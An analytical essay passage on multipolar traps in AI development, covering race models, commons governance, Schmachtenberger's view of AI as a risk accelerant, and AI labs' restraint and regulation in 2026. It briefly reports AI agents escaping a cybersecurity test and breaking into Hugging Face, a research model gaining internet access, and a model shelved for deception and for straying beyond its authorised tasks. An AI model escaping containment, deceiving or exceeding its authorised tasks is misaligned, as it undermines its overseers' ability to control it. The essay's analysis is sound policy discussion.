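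However, choosing partners is little help against a global danger. If a reckless company rushes out an AI system that could harm everyone, careful companies are still at risk even if they refuse to do business with it, so they need some way to restrain it.

The LessWrong post also answers the objection that failure to coordinate needs no special force such as Moloch to explain it, because it is the normal state of affairs, like the lack of a technology nobody has invented yet. The post replies that a steady decline in cooperation is a process with its own law, like the swing of a pendulum. That is true of the model, but the post concedes that real cooperation sometimes increases. The law can therefore describe at most a long-run tendency, and the evidence for that tendency is much weaker than the mathematics.

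### A model of a race to build AI

In the two-developer game, a developer either rushes or doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team decide how much safety to give up. Their model has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- μ is the top of the range from which each team's capability is drawn at random, starting at 0. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.
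- e is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a victory from a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster rises by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and no team then benefits from changing its safety level. If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses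 complete safety.

The formula shows why more teams make the race more dangerous. A team with one rival has an even chance of winning and much to lose from causing a disaster, but a team with forty-nine rivals will probably lose if it doesn't gamble, so it gives up little by gambling. There may be many teams in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, though only a few could have had a realistic chance of being first.

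Information has a less obvious effect. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. More safety would tempt the second team to gamble for the lead. Ignorance prevents this, because no team knows when the race is close. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

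| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Reducing enmity or making skill more important always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. The last two rows are an exception to the rule about the number of teams. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. The fourth row is an exception to the rule about information, because publishing everyone's capabilities is safer there than letting each team know only its own. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for the AI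 industry, and modest changes in either can move the risk from negligible to overwhelming.

Later work has undercut the more surprising result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that public information is less risky than private information. In its model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically, and the first effect outweighs the second. The paper also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports the same two effects and directly revisits the 2013 result.

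Neither result settles whether AI developers should be open about their progress, because in a single race nobody can retaliate. A team learns only how close its rivals are, whereas in a longer contest it can also learn whether they are keeping a promise. This may be why, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. A sensible compromise would be to share evidence about safety practices while saying less about who is ahead, although the same tests often reveal both.

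An experiment with people supports some of this theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe option. Their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, as a strategy of retaliation requires. But participants who were behind were also more likely to choose the unsafe option. That is a problem for any agreement that relies on retaliation, since the player most tempted to break it is the one who expects to lose anyway. The experiment isolates this pressure well, though its participants did not risk a real catastrophe or answer to a board, a regulator or the public.

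### Why many traps stay open

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's main objection to Alexander is that most of his examples turn out better in the real world than the theory predicts. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz finds that dollar auctions are rare, most employers pay more than the minimum wage, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most countries keep military spending to a reasonable share of their economies. In *Perfect Competition*, he argues more generally that perfect competition would destroy every value except the one people compete over, so competition must be imperfect because much of value remains.

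The argument counts against the claim that competitors must sacrifice something they value simply because doing so would bring some advantage. In real markets, products differ, some customers don't switch, and barriers keep new rivals out. These conditions can give a company enough slack to test its products.

It is less effective against Alexander's prediction about the future. Alexander already accepts that life is good in many ways, and attributes this to a temporary surplus of resources that technology will eventually use up. Mowshowitz partly answers this by arguing that people had much that they valued even before modern growth, when most lived close to subsistence. But he writes that the resistance that has worked so far "won't cut it against an AGI". His essay is therefore a good reply to the idea that everything is already a trap, but it leaves the question of advanced AI open.

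Another objection is that the models assume purely selfish players. Concern for others can change the outcome, but how much is needed depends on the payoffs. In the two-developer game, care becomes the better choice only if a developer values its rival's payoff more than a third as much as its own. Each fish farmer would need to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents. Slight concern isn't enough in either case, but if a reckless act endangers millions of people, even a tiny concern for each of them can outweigh a large private gain. Selfishness may therefore be a smaller part of the AI problem than disagreement about the danger, since a developer who thinks its system is safe doesn't believe it is putting anyone at risk.

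The fish farmers could also sign a contract that obliges each of them to run a filter, takes effect only if all thousand sign, and lets a court fine anyone who cheats. Each farmer would then earn $700 a month if everyone signed and nothing if anyone refused. The farmers wouldn't need a ruler to design this solution, but they would need a court, and the last farmer to sign could demand a large payment from the others. States and companies in different countries have no court with comparable power over them, so a contract between them would be hard to enforce.

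The best evidence that people can govern themselves without an outside ruler comes from political scientist Elinor Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*. She studied shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In laboratory experiments, anonymous people who couldn't communicate took too much from a common pool, as theory predicts. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more, even though nothing bound them to what they had said. Game theory predicts that such talk makes no difference. Large field studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also contradicted the assumption that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

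Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to share:

- The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors watch the resource and its users, and answer to the users or are users themselves.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
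- Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
- Governments let the users organise themselves.
- In large systems, small groups work within larger ones.

One of her cases is the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers fought over the best spots until the early 1970s. They then listed the fishing sites, spacing them so that nets at one would not block fish from the next. Each September the fishers draw lots for a starting site, and for part of the season they move one site along every day, so that everyone gets a turn at the good ones. A fisher who sneaks into a good site will meet the person whose turn it is. Monitoring therefore takes almost no extra effort, and it is done by the person the cheating would hurt most.

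This evidence refutes the claim that only a central power can free people from a trap, but it doesn't show that they will usually free themselves. Ostrom also described fisheries that failed, including one at Bodrum, Turkey, where new boats kept arriving and the users never reached a working agreement.

AI development meets some of her conditions more easily than others. There are few enough leading developers for them to know one another, but code is easier to hide than a fishing boat, and new companies can enter the race from anywhere. The hardest condition to meet is that penalties for a first offence should be small. A fisher who cheats at Alanya takes a few fish, gets a warning and can do better the next day. Small penalties make sense only if everyone can survive the first offence, and they might not survive the release of a dangerous AI system.

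## How is AI said to speed up the other dangers?

Schmachtenberger puts AI in a different category from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, because he thinks it makes each of them more likely. Schmachtenberger and Hagens spent more than three hours on the subject in 2023, and Schmachtenberger called AI "an accelerant" of the risks in the metacrisis. His argument contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

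- AI is a danger in itself, because a system that sets its own goals could pursue them at humanity's expense.
- AI amplifies other dangers, because it makes people better at whatever they are trying to do, including building weapons and spying on dissidents.
- AI speeds up the economy, and with it the mining, burning and pollution that the economy depends on.

Schmachtenberger's account of the danger from AI itself comes largely from AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. His own contribution is the argument about amplification and the economy. By that argument, AI would make the world more dangerous even if every system did exactly what its user wanted.

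### Intelligence and wisdom

Schmachtenberger defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argues that a goal is always narrow, because it benefits certain people, over a certain period, by certain measures. For example, an agency that fights hunger may have to show how many people it feeds in order to keep its budget. Fertiliser and pesticide raise that number, but nobody at the agency counts the pollinators they kill or the dead zones they create at sea. As the agency gets better at its task, it can do more damage to everything outside that task, even if its staff are neither greedy nor careless.

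Wisdom limits goals by taking account of what they leave out, and Schmachtenberger ties it closely to restraint. His example is the Sabbath. If people may work seven days a week, some will, and they will get ahead. The rest have to do the same or fall behind, until nobody has time for their children. A rule that everyone must rest one day in seven, with a severe penalty for breaking it, stops this competition. It also gives people a day to think about which goals are worth having.

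In this example the penalty is a large part of why people obey the rule, just as a fine is in the game with two AI developers. Wisdom may explain why a community wants the rule, but people who lack wisdom will obey it too. Schmachtenberger partly accepts this, since he describes law as one of the ways societies have bound intelligence.

A bigger difficulty is that he offers no way to recognise wisdom. He thinks no list of measures can capture everything that matters. If a government adds inequality and carbon emissions to its growth target, a powerful enough AI can still meet all three by sacrificing something that isn't on the list. This warning about optimisation is fair, but if no set of measures is enough, outsiders have no agreed way to check whether an AI developer, or a whole society, has become wise.

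Schmachtenberger concludes that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI inside a system of competing companies and states. To do it safely, he says, the builders would have to aim at "the thriving of all life in perpetuity". This conclusion is too strong as it stands, because airlines compete for profit and still fly safely when regulators, insurers and accident investigators restrain them. He could reply that AI companies face no comparable restraints, and that an airline can learn from a crash because a crash doesn't kill everyone. Both points are reasonable, but they support stronger restraints before a disaster, which would demand less than giving every developer a new purpose.

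### The superorganism

Hagens describes the world economy as a "superorganism", a single organism that has to keep consuming. Households, companies and states organise themselves around profit. Their profits add up to growth, which requires energy, materials and technology. Nobody directs the whole economy. Market prices determine what is extracted and made, and those prices leave out most of the damage.

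Hagens adds that banks create money when they lend but don't create the money needed to pay the interest, so borrowers can repay only if the economy grows. This conclusion is doubtful, because lenders can spend the interest they receive and borrowers can earn it back. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

Schmachtenberger treats economic growth as a side effect of each party pursuing its own goals and gathering resources so as not to fall behind. He therefore names "narrow goal-achieving" as the underlying cause. In his 2018 text, he blamed rivalry and a fragile built world. The newer formulation covers both, but it is harder to test because almost everything people do aims at some narrow goal.

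AI matters to this account because it automates the ability that built the superorganism. In a 2026 episode of his podcast, Hagens described AI research that speeds up AI research as the superorganism "building its own cognitive layer". This is a metaphor, since an economy has no plans, and investors, companies and governments each have their own reasons to pay for AI. Hagens puts the point more plainly by borrowing a remark from Dennis Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, that new tools amplify the priorities of whoever holds them.

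### Stronger attackers

AI can help people design viruses, drones and the chips that run better AI, and produce propaganda, whereas a nuclear weapon does not help its owner design a virus. Military planners call a technology "dual-use" if it has both civilian and military applications, and Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use". A company that trains a model to find cancer drugs may also make it easier for a stranger to design a poison. He adds that people who want to commit mass murder have often lacked engineering skill, which has protected everyone else, but AI could supply that skill.

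Hagens cites an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which suggests that AI may already double or triple the chance that someone who tries to make a biological weapon will succeed. The 2017 model of spreading biotechnology kept each actor's chance of ending civilization fixed while the number of actors grew, but AI could raise both. If twice as many people try and each is three times as likely to succeed, the yearly risk is about six times as high, as long as it remains small.

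For that to happen, AI has to reach people who could not build it themselves. In a forecast to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected many hacking groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It judged that releasing capable open-source models makes it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. Developers can still restrict access to their newest models, so defenders may have some time to prepare before those models' abilities spread.

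The clearest evidence that AI speeds up other dangers comes from computer security. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated hacking software with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models. Security specialists had built much of the software to test their clients' defences. With it, attackers could work faster than unaided humans, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and operate cheaply at scale. In minutes, they could now find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

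Yet the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what it saw. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that stealthier tools might follow.

These findings support a modest version of Schmachtenberger's claim. AI made attackers more productive without changing what they wanted, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts the same. The findings don't show that AI gave attackers destructive powers they would otherwise have lacked. They also count against his view that working on dangers separately achieves little, because the recommended remedy of fixing particular weaknesses would have worked in nearly every case.

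The reassuring part may not last. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) announced a large advance on 1 December. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. Succeeding in a test is different from attacking a real company, and nobody knows how soon criminals will have comparable models.

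AI could also strengthen governments against their own citizens. When Schmachtenberger and Hagens returned to the subject in 2024, Schmachtenberger said that past autocrats could not monitor everything, so rebels could organise unseen. A state could intercept millions of messages but had too few people to read them. AI can read them all and combine them with satellite images and data from household devices. In his terms, AI pushes the world towards both bad attractors, catastrophe and authoritarian control. Using AI for protection therefore poses a dilemma, because a system that can spot a terrorist building a biological weapon can also spot a dissident planning a protest.

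### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, each improvement can bring the next one sooner. This may already have begun. Hagens relays Amodei's statement that AI does most of the coding at Anthropic. That alone doesn't show how much AI has sped up the research, because coding is only part of the work and researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

AI can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build. If AI halves that time once, every later generation takes six months, and progress is faster but steady. If each generation halves the time needed for the next, the intervals are 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. In theory, every future generation would then arrive within two years, though chip shortages and the time needed for experiments would slow progress long before that. The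 share of code that AI writes can't show which pattern a company is following.

Even a single speed-up leaves less time for restraint. In this example, if a law takes three years to pass, three generations of development would go by in that time at the old pace and six at the new one. AI could also help with safety research and legislation. But Schmachtenberger fears that the ability to achieve goals will grow faster than people's judgement about which goals to pursue, and faster research does not by itself improve that judgement.

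### A faster economy

Schmachtenberger says AI affects the environment through its data centres, through its use by mining and oil companies, and through the extra growth it brings to the whole economy. He thinks the data centres get most of the attention and matter least.

AI's effects on energy use are the easiest to measure. Schmachtenberger told Hagens in 2024, citing Bloomberg, that the world's data centres together used more power than all but 16 countries. He added that AI data centres were the fastest-growing part of that demand.

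AI can analyse seismic data to locate mineral and oil deposits, so sites that were too expensive to explore become worth exploiting. Schmachtenberger says that 92% of oil companies have major contracts with AI companies. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how much more oil the world will burn. Some of the oil from newly profitable wells will replace oil from costlier ones, and total use will rise only as far as lower prices lead people to buy more.

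His argument about growth relies on the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. Suppose a new engine needs 10% less fuel for each task. If people then use engines 5% more, total fuel use falls by 5.5%. If they use them 20% more, it rises by 8%. Economists call the extra use a "rebound", and call it "backfire" when it is large enough to wipe out the saving.

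Hagens's evidence for backfire is that energy efficiency has improved by 36% since 1990 while energy use has risen by 63%. But the world's population grew by about half over roughly the same period, and many countries became much richer. Energy use would probably have risen even without the efficiency gains, perhaps by more. Hagens would need to show that efficiency caused the increase.

Hagens makes a stronger case when he turns to growth itself. He says that Amodei expects AI to bring growth of 10 to 20% a year, which would double the economy every four to seven years. Hagens doubts that this is physically possible and asks whether AI might make the economy reach its limits sooner. This part of his argument is strongest if the optimists are right about growth, because if AI adds only a little growth, it will also do less environmental damage.

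Policy could also change the outcome. Schmachtenberger suggests an international agreement to shut down a megawatt of fossil power for every new megawatt of renewable power. Efficiency gains would then no longer lead to burning more fossil fuel. He doubts that AI companies will push for such limits, because their investors want growth.

### The case that AI also protects

Schmachtenberger accepts that a tool that strengthens every goal also strengthens good ones. AI might help to cure cancers, design better reactors and batteries, and detect leaks from gas pipelines, and he says that a parent with a dying child would find any call to slow it down cruel. So AI's many uses don't establish that it does more harm than good. To show that it does, he also needs an asymmetry between the harmful and the protective uses.

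He suggests that destruction is easier than construction, that companies build AI for whoever can pay, and that many of the benefits will come too late. In 2024 he doubted that AI would soon produce fundamental scientific breakthroughs, since it had mostly sped up work that humans were already doing well. That objection is weaker now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. His point about delay still applies to energy. A better design for a fusion plant would help the climate only after people had built enough plants to replace fossil fuels, which would take many years.

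AI is already helping defenders in computer security. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI helps people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But the agency expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

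Defenders against hackers could gain the advantage in the longer term. A software company can release a fix to all its customers at once, and attackers can't use the flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. Biological defence is harder because a vaccine can take months to develop and has to reach people one at a time, while a virus spreads by itself. AI could therefore make the world safer from hackers and more exposed to engineered pandemics in the same decade.

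AI might also make cooperation easier. In the repeated game between two developers, the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if each can detect it soon enough. Inspectors could detect it sooner by using AI to analyse satellite images or computing records. Schmachtenberger hopes that AI will help large societies make decisions with some of the trust and mutual knowledge of small groups, though he does not propose a specific design.

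### What would have to be measured

The number of AI-assisted attacks doesn't show whether AI has made anyone less safe. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 2% succeed, causing 20 breaches. If AI raises the number of attempts to 5,000 but better defences cut the success rate to 0.3%, there are only 15 breaches. AI-assisted attacks can also rise when total attacks do not, because some attackers who now use AI would have attacked anyway. To find the net effect, researchers would need to know how many attacks succeed, how much damage they do, and how much damage there would have been without AI. The last of these is the hardest to find out.

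The other dangers need similar comparisons. For the climate, researchers would have to estimate the emissions AI adds across the whole economy and subtract those it prevents. For AI research, they would have to compare how much AI speeds up safety work with how much it speeds up making models more capable. Nuclear wars and engineered pandemics are too rare to measure by counting them, so researchers would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how much skill it takes to make a dangerous virus and how long it takes to produce a vaccine.

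The results would then need to be weighted by severity. If AI halved ten yearly risks of 0.01% each, it would remove 0.05 percentage points of risk. If it also tripled an eleventh risk of 0.1%, it would add 0.2 points. The total risk would rise even though ten of the eleven risks had shrunk.

Nobody appears to have made this calculation, or even measured the net effect for any one danger. Schmachtenberger told Hagens in 2024 that he was no expert on the energy figures and was offering general principles, and that it would be "awesome to be wrong". AI companies could supply some of this evidence, because they can see how much of their customers' use goes to oil exploration, vaccine research or hacking.

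## Are the AI companies caught in a multipolar trap?

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as attempts to make AI safer, and they now race each other to build the most capable models. The Civilization Research Institute's paper *Reality Check* describes this change, which fits the paper's wider thesis that even the best efforts to solve large problems tend to make them worse.

The companies' histories support the description. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit so that the need for profit would not steer its research. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm to pay for computing power. Amodei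 left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues.

Anthropic had a version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but at first held it back for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market.

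None of this proves that the two companies made AI more dangerous. Google and others were already working on AI in 2015, so the fair comparison is with a race in which no leader started out worried about safety.

### Anthropic's defence

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful developer at the frontier can reduce the risk from everyone's models, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its good practices if they want to hire the same people. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

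Amodei concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. Amodei also accepts that a company can influence others from second place, so Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic needs to lead.

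The 2013 race model shows how much influence the defence requires. If no team knew anyone's capability and Anthropic's arrival increased the number of teams from four to five, the company would have to reduce enmity by a fifth just to keep safety at the same level.

The best recent example of such influence is outside inspection. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that day that his company would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four outside organisations, under rules covering conflicts of interest and the publication of findings.

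Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit. METR, one of the four organisations, had already published an independent investigation of a serious OpenAI incident in August, before Amodei made his commitment. Public anger about that incident was pushing both companies in the same direction. Companies also give up less by admitting inspectors than by delaying, so a rival that copies the inspections might still refuse to slow down.

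### Restraint in 2026

In a strict multipolar trap, no company would give up a competitive advantage on its own, and a company that had promised to be careful would drop the promise when rivals threatened to overtake it. Several events in 2026 contradict the first prediction.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay and that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead,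 a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because investors may have thought the delay trivial or hoped that new laws would hurt rivals more. But in a multipolar trap, a company that is careful alone does worst, and a company whose shares rise when it slows down may not be doing badly.

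The delay will hardly slow AI development as a whole. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to make its own next model safer and harder to steal, which it can do without slowing anyone else, so the estimate is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile.

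A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

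OpenAI stopped work more often than Anthropic, but usually after something had gone wrong. In July its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that risk was growing, citing the break-in and early signs that the company's forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company was taking a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company believed the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

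OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the pause and adds that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that the model had fallen short of the company's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

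Even a selfish company would have had reasons to do some of this. The July agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face, and a developer that can't contain its models puts its business at risk. Shelving a nearly finished product is better evidence of restraint, although customers don't want a deceptive model. The decision set OpenAI back only weeks, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

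Anthropic's restraint is also compatible with a race. A company that gives up six weeks of a three-month lead behaves much like the leader in the 2013 model, which is only as careful as its lead allows. So the events of 2026 are evidence against a strict trap, in which nobody slows down at all, but they don't show that a company would slow down enough to lose the race.

### Promises that gave way

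The evidence better supports the prediction about broken promises. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, have allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment.

Anthropic loosened its rules too. In 2023 it had promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, partly because its leaders saw little sense in restricting themselves while competitors continued. The new policy called for a delay only if Anthropic considered itself ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Berkowitz (2026), covering Amodei's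 September appeal in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, noted that Anthropic had "gone back and forth" on whether slowing down alone was worthwhile.

Competition can also leave less time for safety work, even if the rules don't change. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the date because of Google, but a fixed launch date makes it harder for testers to ask for more time.

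These cases fit the trap better than the delays do, because both companies gave up the promise to be careful whatever their rivals did. But a strict trap would make safety rules collapse, and both companies kept written policies and sometimes followed them to their own disadvantage.

### How laws change the payoffs

The fines in the new American state laws are far too small to outweigh the advantage of rushing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Even the smallest company covered takes in that much revenue in about 18 hours.

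The reporting rules may matter more than the fines, because prompt reports let developers respond sooner to a rival's carelessness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, which is late if AI research keeps accelerating.

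California can also fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. The threat of a fine makes a safety promise more believable to rivals, who no longer have to rely on the developer's goodwill, but it also gives a company a reason to promise less. A law that set minimum standards would avoid this problem, because a developer could not escape those standards by rewriting its own policy.

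The White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force.

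A voluntary accord changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game, such as the stag hunt, a public promise can give rivals the confidence to be careful too. That confidence is harder to create in a large group. Suppose one reckless company would spoil the benefits of care, and each of the six will be careful only if it sees a better than 50% chance that the other five will all be careful. If their decisions are independent, each company has to be about 87% likely to keep its word.

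The federal government can do far more than any of these laws do. In *'All Together Now' in AI*, Parekh (2026) writes that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's as well. Removing one company's models sends its customers to rivals, but restricting every leading developer leaves their competitive positions largely unchanged. A binding rule can therefore hurt a company less than voluntary restraint, even when the rule requires a longer delay.

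Both companies now ask for such rules. Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. He wants federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading developers, combined with government measures that "shift incentives".

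### Companies and countries

Even if American companies all slowed down together, they could still worry about Chinese competition. Amodei estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the delay were shorter than the lead, the main problem would be coordination among American companies, which a federal law could solve. A longer delay could let Chinese developers move ahead unless those developers also slowed down.

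The estimates suggest that if every American developer waited 60 days before using a new model for research, and this delayed superintelligence by about four months, the United States could still be ahead. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei hoped to gain in September, would use up the whole lead. The lead might shrink more slowly in practice, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and might slow down when those models stop improving. But no government is likely to rely on that.

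Amodei wants to extend America's lead by keeping the most advanced chips out of China while seeking agreement with Beijing on safety. Each policy makes sense separately, but they conflict. Chip controls give American developers time to be careful, but they are also a sign to Beijing that Washington intends to stay ahead. If Chinese leaders expect any agreement to keep their country behind, they have less reason to sign it.

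Cooperation between the United States and China has barely begun. The White House has announced a hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but neither government can use it to check whether the other is secretly training a more powerful model. Parekh observed that in September neither Washington nor Beijing joined the company leaders who endorsed Amodei's proposal.

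Lifland and his colleagues think the American lead is far too short. In their view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which requires a deal with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. A pause is more convincing than a speech because the United States would give up progress by pausing. But it would be a serious mistake if China used the time to catch up and then refused a deal, so the plan depends on someone noticing early enough that China was doing this.

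### Which game fits best?

Companies in different games can make the same public statements. A company in a prisoner's dilemma wants a law that binds everyone, because it prefers universal care to a universal rush. So the many calls for regulation don't show that the companies would keep a voluntary agreement. Three possible games differ as follows:

| Game | Would a company support a rule that binds everyone? | Would it slow down voluntarily if it trusted its rivals to do so? |
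|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Assurance game | Yes | Yes |
| Race it wants to win | Only if the rule protects its position | No |

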